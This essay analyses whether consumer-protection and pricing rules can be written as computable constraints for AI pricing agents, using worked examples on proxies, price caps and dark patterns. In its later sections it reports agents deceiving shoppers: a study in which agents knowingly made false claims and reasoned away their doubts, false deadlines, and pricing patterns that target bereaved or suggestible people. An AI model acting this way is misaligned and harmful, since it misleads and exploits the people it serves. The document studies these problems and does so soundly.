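Most rules about data and prices can be computed. A program can check that a notice appeared, that the agent never received forbidden data, or that two customers saw the same price. But an agent can often pass such a check and still charge shoppers all they are willing to pay, because the rule doesn't limit their losses. Writing each rule as a constraint shows where this happens.

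### A notice leaves the price alone

Let *uᵢ* be 1 if the agent used personal data to set the price for shopper *i*, and let *nᵢ* be 1 if that shopper saw a notice. New York's 2025 rule is then

$$n_i \ge u_i \quad \text{for every shopper } i$$

The agent needs to observe only its own inputs and its own page. A program can also check where the notice appears. According to Duane Morris, it must be on, at or near every display of the price. But the constraint doesn't include *pᵢ*, so an agent that shows everyone the notice can still earn the full $1,400.

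Other versions of the notice are harder to compute. Connecticut requires notice only for price increases, so a seller needs a baseline price to compare against. The notice the FTC proposes must state the basis for the personalization. A seller whose model uses hundreds of inputs can list them all, but may be unable to explain truthfully in one sentence why a particular shopper got a particular price.

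A notice could still restrain prices if buyers reacted to it. *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 210 adults in Dublin and 210 in Santiago. Participants shopped in a simulated store where two retailers sold equivalent items on separate tabs, and one retailer personalized some of its prices. A third of the participants saw repeated notices that the retailer had used their data. Another third saw notices that also said their prices might be higher or lower than other people's, and the rest saw no notice.

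Between 6% and 38% of participants in Dublin and between 4% and 15% in Santiago recalled a notice, depending on how strong it was and what counted as recall. The OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* could not confirm that the notices significantly changed what people bought, though with about 70 people per version in each city, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Where the personalizing retailer had raised its prices, participants paid 2% more on average than the same purchases would have cost from the competitor on the other tab. They did care about the practice, since most called it unfair even when it gave them a discount. The conditions favored the notices, because the competitor was one click away.

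Notices had more effect when buyers dealt with the same algorithm repeatedly. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered participants a $10 gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Someone who valued the card at $9 and bought whenever it cost less would gain $4 over four rounds. By refusing twice and then buying at $5 and $6, the same person would gain $7.

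Some participants held back like this, and the effect was stronger when Porat told them that their purchases could change later prices. There was also some evidence that they refused prices below what the card was worth to them. Participants who could withhold their data did so after buying and left their refusals on record, which made them look less willing to pay. Disclosure can therefore restrain an agent that learns from repeat customers, though those customers miss some worthwhile purchases. It helps much less when someone buys only once or can't wait.

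### Forbidden facts come back through permitted ones

If *x* is the permitted data, *z* the forbidden trait and *f* the agent's pricing rule, a data-use rule requires that

$$f(x,z) = f(x,z') \quad \text{for all } x, z, z'$$

A seller can guarantee this by never giving the agent *z*. Unfortunately, the agent may not need it.

Suppose the law forbids prices based on whether a shopper has children. In the original market, 28 of the 40 parents and 12 of the 60 other shoppers would pay $20. An agent that could identify the parents would charge them $20 and everyone else $10, and earn $1,160.

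Now the seller deletes that fact but keeps the time of each visit. Thirty parents and ten others shop after nine in the evening. If parents who shop late are as likely to pay $20 as other parents, and the same is true of non-parents, 23 of these 40 people would pay $20. The agent would earn $460 by charging all of them $20, or $400 by charging $10, so it charges $20. With $600 from the daytime shoppers, total revenue is $1,060. Without any data about children, the agent still shows the higher price to three-quarters of the parents and a sixth of the other shoppers.

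*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives real examples of such proxies, including names on résumés and browsing histories that reveal gender. Proxies can be hard to spot because an algorithm can build one from features that each seem harmless, as Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* Suppose half of parents own a large car and half shop at weekends, and the same is true of other shoppers. Neither fact alone helps identify parents. But if every parent has both characteristics or neither, and every other shopper has exactly one, the two facts together identify the parents perfectly.

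#### Removing correlated inputs

Deleting the time of visit as well would bring back the single price of $10. The seller then has to decide how strong a correlation is too strong. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for the value of an input that reveals the most about group membership, and measures the strength of that evidence as *B*:

$$\frac{P(z=1\mid x)}{P(z=0\mid x)} = B \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

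Here *π* is the group's share of all shoppers. Parents make up 40% of all shoppers but 75% of evening shoppers, so knowing that someone shops in the evening raises the odds that they are a parent from 2:3 to 3:1, and *B* is 4.5. Sharma leaves each company to decide whether 4.5 is too much, and cites a complaint that regulators offer no concrete guidance. One simpler rule would be to remove any input that identifies a group's members with 95% confidence. But *B* would have to reach 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so rare groups would get the least protection.

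Removal also makes the model less accurate. Sharma's alternative is to adjust the input, for example by trimming the length of a credit history so that it no longer reveals a borrower's age but still helps predict risk. But the test examines one input at a time, so it would not flag the large car or the weekend visits.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210*, which the governor vetoed, tried to avoid the problem by covering almost everything. Its "surveillance data" included anything a seller observed or inferred about a person's characteristics or online behavior, or about a group the person belonged to. But the bill allowed price differences justified by time. The seller could charge everybody $10 during the day and $20 after nine without using personal data. Unless shoppers changed their habits, the same parents would pay the same prices as before.

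#### Requiring independence

Instead of restricting inputs, a rule can require the prices themselves to be statistically independent of the trait. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* applies this to customers who cost the same to serve. For every possible price *t*,

$$P(p_i \le t \mid z_i = 1, c_i) = P(p_i \le t \mid z_i = 0, c_i)$$

where *cᵢ* is the cost of serving customer *i*. This catches every proxy, including combinations. To apply it, however, somebody must know which shoppers are parents, which is exactly what the data-use rule keeps from the agent. Sharma's method suggests a compromise, in which the seller uses the trait for training and testing but not when setting a live price.

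In the example, an agent that can judge shoppers only by parenthood and time of visit would go back to charging everyone $10. An agent that had learned each person's exact willingness to pay could earn more, $1,200, by charging $20 to 20% of each group (8 of the 40 parents and 12 of the 60 other shoppers). Twenty parents who would have paid $20 would then pay $10.

The same rule can also shut people out. If 60 shoppers were parents and 40 were not, with the proportion of high payers in each group unchanged, the agent's best option would be to show $20 to 70% of each group. Among the non-parents, 28 people would see $20 and only 8 would buy. The agent would show $20 to the other 20, who were certain to refuse, only to equalize the share of each group that sees that price.

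According to *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, a seller that knows how much each buyer would pay may lose little under this rule. In one example, the seller keeps at least 95% of the total gains from trade, while the best single price would earn it under 40%. A stricter version, which also equalizes who buys and what they pay, lowers the surplus of the group with lower valuations and raises the other group's. If the law instead required equal average surplus, the seller could charge all buyers the most they would pay, since both groups would then have zero surplus.

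#### Asking what would have happened

A third remedy requires that changing the trait alone would not change the price. If this means changing one entry in the agent's data, any agent that never received the entry passes. The stronger version imagines the same shopper without children, along with everything else that would then be different:

$$p_i(z \leftarrow 1) = p_i(z \leftarrow 0)$$

The evening price violates the constraint if having children makes people shop late. The same agent satisfies it if people in their thirties tend both to have children and to shop late, because changing parenthood alone would then leave the hour of the visit and the price unchanged. The sales records could be identical in both cases, so applying the constraint requires a causal theory that no pricing log contains.

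*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) poses the more practical question of whether the output would change if someone intervened on the proxy. A tester can submit the same shopper's profile at noon and at ten in the evening and compare prices. But someone must first decide whether the hour is a proxy for parenthood or a legitimate reason for a different price.

Some US insurance regulators already require companies to show that their pricing doesn't discriminate. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ran two tests for such discrimination on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. The first compared quotes in areas of similar risk, and every insurer failed it, with quotes between $34 and $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white ones. The second looked for rating factors that act as proxies for race by checking whether a factor's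 estimated effect changed when the statistical model included race.

For the same prices, the usual formula for the second test flagged no insurers, and a corrected one flagged 16. The usual formula assumes that quotes contain random noise, but a pricing program normally returns the same quote for the same profile. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker don't use the results to judge any company. The results do show that a specification has to include the statistical formula.

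### No increases, only discounts

The simplest price-comparison rule forbids the seller to raise anyone's price above a standard price *p̄* on the basis of personal data:

$$p_i \le \bar p \quad \text{for every shopper } i$$

The agent can check this instantly, but the seller chooses *p̄*. If the seller sets the standard price at $20 and sends personal $10 "discounts" to the sixty low payers, revenue is $1,400, consumer surplus is zero, and no one's price has gone up. The seller doesn't have to lie about the standard price, because forty people do pay $20.

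The table shows what happens in the original market under several repairs, if the agent knows what everyone would pay.

| Rule | Seller's best response | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No increases above the standard price | $20 standard, 60 discounts to $10 | $1,400 | $0 | 100 |
| Discounts only by a public criterion that sorts imperfectly | $20 standard, $10 for the 55 who qualify | $1,150 | $100 | 85 |
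| At least 50% of sales at the standard price | $20 standard, 40 discounts to $10 | $1,200 | $0 | 80 |
| At least 80% of sales at the standard price | $10 for everyone | $1,000 | $400 | 100 |
| Highest and lowest prices at most $5 apart | $10 and $15 | $1,200 | $200 | 100 |

The California Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026), which never became law, combined a definition of the standard price with public eligibility criteria for discounts. A discount had to be "verifiably lower" than a bona fide price that the seller had publicly disclosed and made widely available. The $20 price might well pass, so most of the protection would come from having to publish who qualifies. In the table, 45 low payers and 10 high payers meet the published criterion. How much the seller loses depends entirely on how well the criterion separates low payers from high payers, and a seller with good data can look for one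 that separates them well. The criterion for the student discount described earlier would separate them perfectly.

This bill and Colorado's also exempted discounts for customers trying to cancel. A seller could offer a free month, charge $20 afterwards and have its retention agent offer $10 to anyone who starts to cancel. The sixty low payers would start to cancel and get the discount, while the forty high payers would keep paying $20. Colorado's bill required such discounts to be in good faith, and a court might use that requirement against a seller who planned this. California's bill covered only physical goods.

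Requiring a minimum share of sales at the standard price can backfire. If the share is 50%, the seller keeps the $20 standard price and doesn't offer discounts to 20 low payers. Charging everyone $10 becomes more profitable only when the required share exceeds two-thirds. A regulator would need to know a good deal about demand to choose that number, and two-thirds would be wrong for a different market.

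A cap on the spread limits what high payers can lose without anyone having to define a standard price. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, study two versions:

$$\max_i p_i - \min_i p_i \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\max_i p_i - c}{\min_i p_i - c} \le \gamma$$

Here *c* is the cost of supplying one unit. For common smooth distributions of willingness to pay, Xu and colleagues find that both caps move surplus from the seller to consumers, but total surplus falls because some people no longer buy. For the same loss of profit, the cap on the difference helps consumers more. The cap on the ratio is easier to apply across products, since a $5 difference is large for milk but small for a television.

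A tighter cap can leave shoppers worse off, as it does in the reversed market, with forty low payers and sixty high payers. Under a cap of $4, the seller charges $10 and $14 and earns $1,240, and shoppers keep $360. Under a cap of $3, prices of $10 and $13 would earn only $1,180, so the seller charges everyone $20 instead. It earns $1,200, the low payers don't buy, and shoppers keep nothing.

### Which customers are alike?

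The Chinese rules compare customers with each other. If *d(i, j)* measures how different the trading conditions of two customers are, like treatment means

$$|p_i - p_j| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } d(i,j) \le \delta$$

The strictest version sets *ε* and *δ* to zero, so that customers in the same conditions see the same price. In the running example, where all 100 shoppers are in the same conditions, the seller must charge one price. The standard-price workaround fails because the rule applies regardless of which price the seller calls a discount. The agent can sort customers into classes with equal conditions and compare the highest and lowest price in each, rather than compare every pair of customers.

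Whether a price complies then depends on what *d* measures. If it measured differences in willingness to pay, a seller could charge each shopper the most they would pay and still comply, because people willing to pay the same amount would see the same price. The Chinese antitrust guidelines prevent this by leaving preferences out of the comparison, but a seller could try to bring them back in through the exception for customers' "actual needs".

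Cost looks like a safer basis for comparing customers, and the Californian and Colorado bills also allowed price differences that reflect it. A seller can take the cost of delivery from an invoice, but a lender has to predict how likely a borrower is to default, and may do so with the same personal data and proxies that the rule was meant to exclude. A seller might likewise predict which shoppers will return goods or call customer service. Unless someone else supplies or checks these estimates, the seller partly decides which customers count as alike.

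Another gap arises when a rule allows small price differences between similar customers, because those differences can add up. If customers who live within one kilometer of each other may pay prices up to $1 apart, prices can rise from $10 to $20 over ten kilometers without breaking the rule.

Treating similar people alike also interferes with learning, because an agent that tests prices must show similar people different prices. The Chinese guidelines accept random transactions under fair rules, whereas California's bill would have counted random price variation between website visitors as surveillance pricing. Even a looser limit on price differences has a cost. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* proves that when a seller must keep two groups' prices close while it learns, its unavoidable loss grows as *T*<sup>4/5</sup>, where *T* is the number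 of selling periods. At that rate, ten times as many periods would multiply the loss by about 6.3.

### Equal prices, unequal access

Some laws protect groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, and a seller might be told to treat two groups equally. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, consider four quantities that a rule could equalize: the price *p*, the share *D* of the group that buys, the average surplus *S*, and the average willingness to pay *N* among those who don't buy. For any group, these add up to its average willingness to pay:

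$$\mathbb{E}[V] = N(1-D) + S + pD$$

If all four quantities were the same for both groups, the right-hand side would be too. So when two groups differ in their average willingness to pay, no prices can satisfy all four kinds of equality. Under the simplest demand models, prices usually can't satisfy even two at once.

Suppose students' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and other shoppers' between $0 and $20, with equal numbers of each and no costs. An unrestricted seller charges students $5 and the others $10, and half of each group buys. If the law requires one price, the seller chooses about $6.67, and a third of the students and two-thirds of the others buy. The average student's surplus falls from $1.25 to $0.56, while the average for the others rises from $2.50 to $4.44. Total welfare, meaning profit plus consumer surplus, rises by about 4%, but students, who started with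 less surplus, are worse off.

If the other shoppers' valuations ran up to $40, the seller's best single price would be $20. No students would buy, and everyone else would pay the same price as before the rule, so nobody would gain. Cohen and colleagues show that this risk is general when demand is linear, as it is here. Narrowing a price gap raises welfare until the seller stops selling to the group with lower valuations. In one of their examples, that happens once the rule has closed about a fifth of the gap. In this model, requiring equal shares of buyers or equal average surplus always lowers welfare, while equalizing *N* always raises it.

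Those results assume that the seller knows each group's demand, but an agent has to estimate it. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) compare putting the constraint into the estimation with putting it into the later choice of prices. When the groups are similar in size and have faced similar prices, consumers do better if a price constraint goes into the estimation, but a constraint on the share of buyers works better at the pricing stage. A common requirement in machine learning, that the demand estimates be equally accurate for both groups, can be met in two ways that have opposite effects on consumers.

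Elmachtoub and colleagues also compared constraining prices with constraining estimates on data about a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, with customers grouped by income. When the goal was equal access to the vaccine, constraining prices gave higher profit, consumer surplus and welfare. For the other kinds of equality they tested, neither approach was better on every measure, so the seller or regulator would have to choose between profit and consumer surplus.

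## Can tests about effects on people be computed?

A program can compute these tests only in part. Sellers can measure how much a page design changes what people buy. But the tests also depend on whether the design impaired people's judgment, how much they lost and sometimes what the seller knew, and sales records contain little of this information.

### Distortion as a difference in sales

Material distortion under EU law depends partly on whether a practice led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The simplest way to put a number on that is to compare the agent's design, *a*, with a neutral one, *a₀*, at the same price *p*:

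$$D(a) = P(\text{buy} \mid a, p) - P(\text{buy} \mid a_0, p)$$

In the original market, 40 of the 100 shoppers buy at $20 from a plain page. With the false claim that the offer is about to end, 55 buy, so *D* is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The price has to stay fixed in this comparison because raising it from $10 to $20 on a plain page cuts sales from 100 to 40 without misleading anyone.

A seller can estimate *D* by showing each page to randomly chosen visitors. If 100 people see each page, and 55 and 40 of them buy, the 95% confidence interval for *D* runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. With 10,000 people per page and the same purchase rates, it runs from 13.6 to 16.4. A large shop can therefore measure the effect well, but a small one may be unable to tell a strong dark pattern from a weak one.

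*D* is good evidence of distortion, but a judge could find distortion without it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a consumer authority only has to show that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that anyone's behavior actually changed.

No design is wholly neutral, either. If a seller offers a monthly plan and an annual plan, one has to come first. Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers choose the annual plan when it comes first and 30 of 100 when it comes second. Putting it first raises its share by 20 percentage points compared with the opposite order, and by 10 compared with a random order. If the seller treats the annual-first page as the baseline, the measured distortion is zero. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for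 software that recommends posts or videos. Removing the software could mean random recommendations, the newest posts first, a competitor's software or no platform at all.

Useful information also changes choices. A prominent notice that a subscription renews automatically may reduce sales by 15 points, and a true statement that it works offline may raise them by 15. For facts that the seller can check, one solution is to measure beliefs as well as purchases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, uses the shift in people's beliefs to measure the effects of manipulation. True information shifts beliefs too, so a specification would have to measure whether they moved away from the truth:

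$$E = |b_{\text{after}} - \theta| - |b_{\text{before}} - \theta|$$

Here *b* is the probability a shopper assigns to the offer ending tonight, and *θ* is 1 if it does end tonight and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a countdown raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.8. The shopper's error grows by 0.6 if the deadline is false and shrinks by 0.6 if it is real, although the effect on sales may be the same in both cases.

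The measure can also catch true but misleading statements, if researchers ask about the right belief. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone tries to keep a person from flying by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but the listener now estimates the risk less accurately. The measure doesn't help with the gym member who overestimates how often they will go, because nobody knows the true figure when they sign up.

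An average can also hide opposite reactions. The false claim could produce 55 sales against 40 by persuading 15 people and putting nobody off, or by persuading 55 people and putting off all 40 who would otherwise have bought. An experiment that shows each person only one page can't distinguish these cases.

Averaging *D* over all shoppers can hide harm to a small group. Suppose an agent targets the two most suggestible shoppers out of 100, as Williams and Carroll's models did with the vulnerable 2%, and raises each one's chance of buying from 10% to 90%. *D* is 80 percentage points for those two shoppers but only 1.6 across all 100. The seller could calculate *D* separately for each group if it knew which groups to look at and had enough visitors in each.

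When manipulation is closely tailored, authorities can use the targeted person as the benchmark, but no experiment can estimate *D* for one person at one moment, because that person saw only one page. Carroll and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Willis's concern that a company that tailors its marketing to each person and time of day may produce too many versions to monitor or recover later.

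Finally, the programmer needs a threshold. EU law requires an appreciable impairment of people's ability to decide, and the Commission says only that this goes beyond "minor or negligible impacts". The mild dark pattern in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points, so a ceiling of 5 points would forbid it and a ceiling of 15 would allow it. That increase more than doubled acceptance, whereas the same increase in points from 60% to 74.5% would raise it by only about a quarter. The legal definition doesn't specify whether to measure the effect in percentage points or as a proportional increase.

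### Unfairness as three estimates

The FTC's unfairness test avoids the idea of a neutral design, but it requires estimates of how much consumers lost, which losses they could reasonably have avoided, and what benefits the practice brought. In symbols, a practice is unfair if

$$\sum_i h_i\,(1-g_i) \;>\; B$$

and the left side is also large enough to count as substantial. Here *hᵢ* is the loss to customer *i*, *gᵢ* is 1 if that customer could reasonably have avoided it and 0 otherwise, and *B* is the total benefit to consumers and competition.

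Suppose 20 of 100 subscribers no longer want a service that costs $10 a month. A long cancellation process makes each of them pay for three extra months and lose $2 worth of time. Five found the button easily but put off cancelling, which leaves 15 with losses they couldn't reasonably avoid. The same process offers a discount of $5 a month for three months, and 10 other subscribers accept it, saving $150 in total.

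If the service is worth $4 a month to the people trying to leave, each of the fifteen loses $20, and the process is unfair if the total loss of $300 is substantial. If the service is worth $8 a month to them, each loses only $8, and the process is not unfair because the benefits exceed the total loss of $120. The answer changes at a value of about $7.33 a month, but payment records don't contain what the service is worth to these people.

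| Estimate | What the seller's records show | What they don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Extra payments, time spent on the page | What the service was worth to each customer |
| Avoidability | Which buttons appeared and who pressed them | What customers noticed, understood and could realistically have done |
| Offsetting benefits | Discounts that customers accepted | Whether prices would have risen without the practice |

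The seller could fill some of these gaps by surveying former customers or paying people to try to cancel. But judging avoidability also means deciding how much effort to expect of consumers. The FTC's 1980 policy statement says that consumers could in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, but that this may be too expensive to be practical. A program would need a limit on the effort and expense expected of consumers, and the statement doesn't give one.

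The benefits depend on the alternative as well. The seller could have offered the discount without the long process, so the $150 arguably shouldn't count. The FTC also considers the burden a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate, which an agent choosing between two cancellation pages has no way to estimate. But the FTC doesn't ordinarily treat emotional effects as injury, so the seller doesn't have to estimate a dollar value for annoyance.

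### The AI Act's chain of conditions

The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems applies only if every condition in a chain is true:

$$\text{banned} = \mathbf{1}[\text{system in use}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{forbidden technique}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{material distortion}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{significant harm}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so the ban doesn't cover a practice if any bracket is 0. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion, and from the distortion to the harm. The ban can apply as soon as the system is put on the market, even if it isn't in use yet.

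For ordinary shopping, the last condition excludes the most cases. The Commission's guidelines require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case", so a program would have to check the largest individual loss, not the total. Suppose the threshold were $1,000 per person. An agent that tricked ten people out of $8,000 each would fall within the ban, but one that tricked a million people out of $8 each would not, even though it took a hundred times as much in total.

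The real threshold is more flexible than a dollar figure. It can be lower for vulnerable people, and short-term harm matters more if it happens often, so $8 a month over ten years ($960 in total) might qualify. The Commission's examples of potentially significant harm include insurance pricing that exploits poor people's circumstances to charge them more.

The guidelines describe a case very close to personalized pricing, in which a system secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but under its reading of the act, the ban still requires significant harm. If the system sold someone a $20 subscription this way, the seller's legal risk would probably come from consumer and data protection law instead.

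Incidental manipulative behavior doesn't count as purposeful if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A company can document its precautions by keeping records of the tests it ran and the safeguards it installed, but it can't document what each customer would otherwise have decided. Even so, an agent can't use records of precautions to decide whether its next message is lawful.

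### What the seller has to know

The proposed EU ban on harmful personalized prices adds the condition that the seller knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, without obliging the seller to find out. If *x* is what the seller has observed about a customer, the ban depends on

$$q(x) = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid x)$$

whereas a pricing model estimates

$$r(x) = P(\text{buys at } \$20 \mid x)$$

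A model can learn *r* from sales alone and never calculate *q*. In the earlier example, ten of the forty high payers are bereaved. Suppose that twelve shoppers visit after midnight without looking at any competing offer. Nine of them are bereaved, and eleven of the twelve would pay $20. The agent earns $220 by charging this group $20, compared with $120 if it charges them $10. Only 29 of the other 88 shoppers would pay $20, so the agent charges them $10 and earns $880. Total revenue is $1,100, $100 more than without the pattern.

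The ten bereaved shoppers see an average price of $19, compared with $10.33 for the other ninety. But the seller's database has no field for grief, and the model has learned only that midnight visitors who don't compare prices tend to accept $20. Even if someone calculated *q* for these visitors, the result, 75%, might fall short of reasonable certainty.

The AI Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also treats proxies unevenly. The European Commission says the ban doesn't cover targeting by phone model, travel habits or the size of someone's city, since these don't identify people in a specific socio-economic situation. Targeting by postcode may be covered if postcodes closely match such a group. Loneliness falls outside the ban because anyone can experience it, although the ban on manipulation may still apply.

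Sellers have a serious privacy argument for the knowledge condition. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published by a data policy think tank before the proposal appeared, warns that a broad duty to protect vulnerable people could make companies collect more sensitive data about everyone. Health, finances and state of mind change, so companies might have to keep monitoring them. A post on Oxford Law Blogs makes the related point that vulnerability itself becomes personalized when it arises from a system that personalizes everything else. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, recommends a "reasonable certainty" condition for advertising that profiles minors.

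The argument is much weaker for a seller that already profiles its customers. The midnight pattern uses data that the seller has collected and is profiting from. The condition gives the seller a reason not to find out what the pattern means, because investigating and finding the nine bereaved shoppers would give it the knowledge that triggers the ban.

A condition based on what the seller could reasonably have foreseen would reduce this incentive to stay ignorant. The 2005 directive already uses such a condition for vulnerable groups, and the AI Act guidelines use one for harm. The seller could test for foreseeable effects without identifying any live customer. It could recruit a few hundred volunteers who agree to share their circumstances, then run their browsing data through the pricing model and compare the prices. The test would reveal the gap between $19 and $10.33, and the seller could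 then drop the pattern for everyone. However, volunteers may differ from other customers, and the seller would still have to decide which kinds of vulnerability to test.

### Formal definitions of manipulation

Computer scientists have tried to define manipulation in terms that apply to software. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The table adds deception and induced preference change, and matches each concept with the closest legal element.

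| Formal concept | Closest legal element | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: changing the shopper's mind raises the agent's reward | The "objective" of distorting behavior in the AI Act | Honest explanations raise the reward too |
| Intent: the agent acts as it does because of the effect | "Purposefully" manipulative techniques | Harm that arises by accident |
| Covertness: the shopper is unaware of how the agent is influencing them | Subliminal techniques; impaired ability to make an informed decision | Pressure that people notice but can't resist |
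| Harm: the shopper is worse off than without the action | Significant harm; substantial injury | Which alternative to use for the comparison |
| Deception: the agent deliberately exploits a false belief it doesn't share | Deceptive techniques and practices | False statements that the agent treats as true |
| Induced preference change: the agent changes what the shopper wants | No direct equivalent | Whether the change is good for the shopper |

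Carroll and colleagues look for incentives by drawing the causal links between an agent's action and its reward. If a path runs through the user's beliefs or wishes, the agent has an incentive to influence them. If an agent falsely claims that stock is low, the path runs from that claim to the shopper's belief about stock, then to the purchase and the revenue. A helpful answer about the product follows a similar path, so this analysis shows where manipulation could arise but can't distinguish it from good service.

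Researchers can test for intent by changing the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, they could retrain the agent in a simulated shop where claims about shortages have no effect on sales. If the claims disappear, the agent had been making them because they increased sales. If they continue, it may only have been copying human sales talk. Intent also matters for agents that learn by experiment, which might try a false countdown once, at random, and never repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation would be too broad, but a blacklist would still forbid it.

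*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the act became law, proposed using incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques". The Commission's later guidelines are broader and include any technique that objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if they notice the influence but can't resist it. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people often misunderstand how software works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

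Deception has a more precise definition, which comes from work by Ward and colleagues. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets it out, an agent deceives a person about a statement if

- the agent intentionally causes the person's decision;
- the person has a false belief about the statement;
- the agent doesn't believe the statement.

Researchers can test for intention, as defined here, by changing an agent's inputs and watching its behavior. For example, an agent that invents a deadline intends to cause the sale if it would have shown the honest page to a shopper who was certain to buy anyway. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recommends this approach because evaluators can use it without knowing what goes on inside the agent. The definition also covers true statements and omissions. "Only two left at this price" may be accurate, but it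 misleads a shopper if another 500 are available for one cent more.

The formal definition's condition about the agent's own belief can create a loophole. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to weigh honesty against confidentiality and finishing a task. Twenty agents acknowledged that a claim was false and then made it. Eighteen of them reasoned away their doubts before sending the claim, and twelve came to treat it as true. Whether those twelve deceived anyone under the formal definition depends on when researchers assess their beliefs.

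US consumer law is stricter because it doesn't require intent, as *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) emphasizes. Comparing each statement with the facts available to the seller is also simpler to specify than a test of what the agent believes. Carroll and colleagues report, however, that courts treat proof of intent as key evidence even where the law doesn't require it.

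Induced preference change concerns what people want, not what they believe. A developer can subtract a penalty from revenue for moving people's preferences away from what they would otherwise have been:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i p_i y_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \big|v_i^{\text{after}} - v_i^{\text{natural}}\big|\Big]$$

Suppose a shopper is willing to pay $10 a month for coffee deliveries. After a month of messages from the agent, that amount rises to $14, but without the messages it would have risen to $12 as the shopper got used to better coffee. The penalty applies to the $2 that the agent added. If the formula used the shopper's starting point instead, the penalty would apply to the whole $4, including the $2 that the agent didn't cause.

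Estimating the natural change requires a model of how tastes develop without the agent. Developers must also decide which changes to penalize. Otherwise, an agent that taught the shopper to brew coffee well would incur the same penalty as one that created a craving. As Carroll and colleagues point out, software that teaches mathematics would be useless if it couldn't change its students. Legal tests don't generally forbid sellers from changing people's tastes, and the Commission accepts that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

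A developer could instead train the agent in a simulation where its messages can't change people's tastes, so that it has nothing to gain by trying. The developer could also ask people beforehand how much they want to spend, and afterwards whether they approve of any change. The answers would provide a baseline that customers chose themselves, although a seller that profits from higher spending has little reason to ask.

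### Blacklists and general standards

Blacklists are the easiest effect rules to program, because the legislature has already decided that the listed designs are unfair. A check for false deadlines can be very simple:

$$c = \mathbf{1}[\text{the page says the price ends at time } T]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{the same price is available just after } T]$$

To compute this test, the agent needs only its own pages and prices, not the shopper's beliefs, losses or alternatives. When it shows the deadline, it must also commit to keeping it, because the second part of the test can be checked only afterwards.

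But an agent could easily evade a check this specific. It could replace the countdown with "I can't promise this price tomorrow", which is true of nearly every price and might work just as well. US lawmakers anticipated this problem. According to the FTC, Congress described unfair practices in general terms because any list would soon become outdated or leave loopholes. A 1914 congressional report called defining each unfair practice "an endless task".

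A list can close some loopholes by describing designs more broadly, but broader items are harder to compute. Suppose a rule is that refusing an offer must take no more clicks than accepting it. A seller could use one click for each and make the refusal page take 30 seconds to load. EDRi's *DFA position paper* (2026) would treat any interface that makes refusal harder than acceptance as deceptive, including when small obstacles add up across several steps. That covers the slow page, but a program would need to measure difficulty, such as by the time people take or the share who give up, instead of just counting clicks.

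Lists also include designs that have little effect. *SusBench* (2025) tested how people and AI agents react to dark patterns on websites. Guilt-inducing refusal buttons and false claims about other customers had limited influence, while hiding information was much more effective. Including ineffective designs is a weak objection to prohibiting false claims, because banning an ineffective lie does not harm honest sellers. It is a stronger objection to banning repeated requests, since a second reminder can help someone who forgot.

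A general standard can cover new tricks, but stating it in words may not change what an agent does. *Trilemma* also tested an added instruction to be honest. False claims came from 28 of 100 agents with the instruction and 30 without it, a difference within the range of chance. Most proposals therefore combine a general standard with a list. EDRi wants a general duty of fairness, clear bans and a short "grey list" of practices whose harm depends on context. CIPL, which opposes a new category of vulnerability, also favors defining unfair practices more precisely.

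When a law combines specific rules with general bans, obeying the specific rules may not be enough. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether an addictive feature that has the required off switch could still break the proposed act's general bans, and argues that the switch should never become a convenient defense. An agent therefore can't prove that it complies with the law just by obeying every specific rule.

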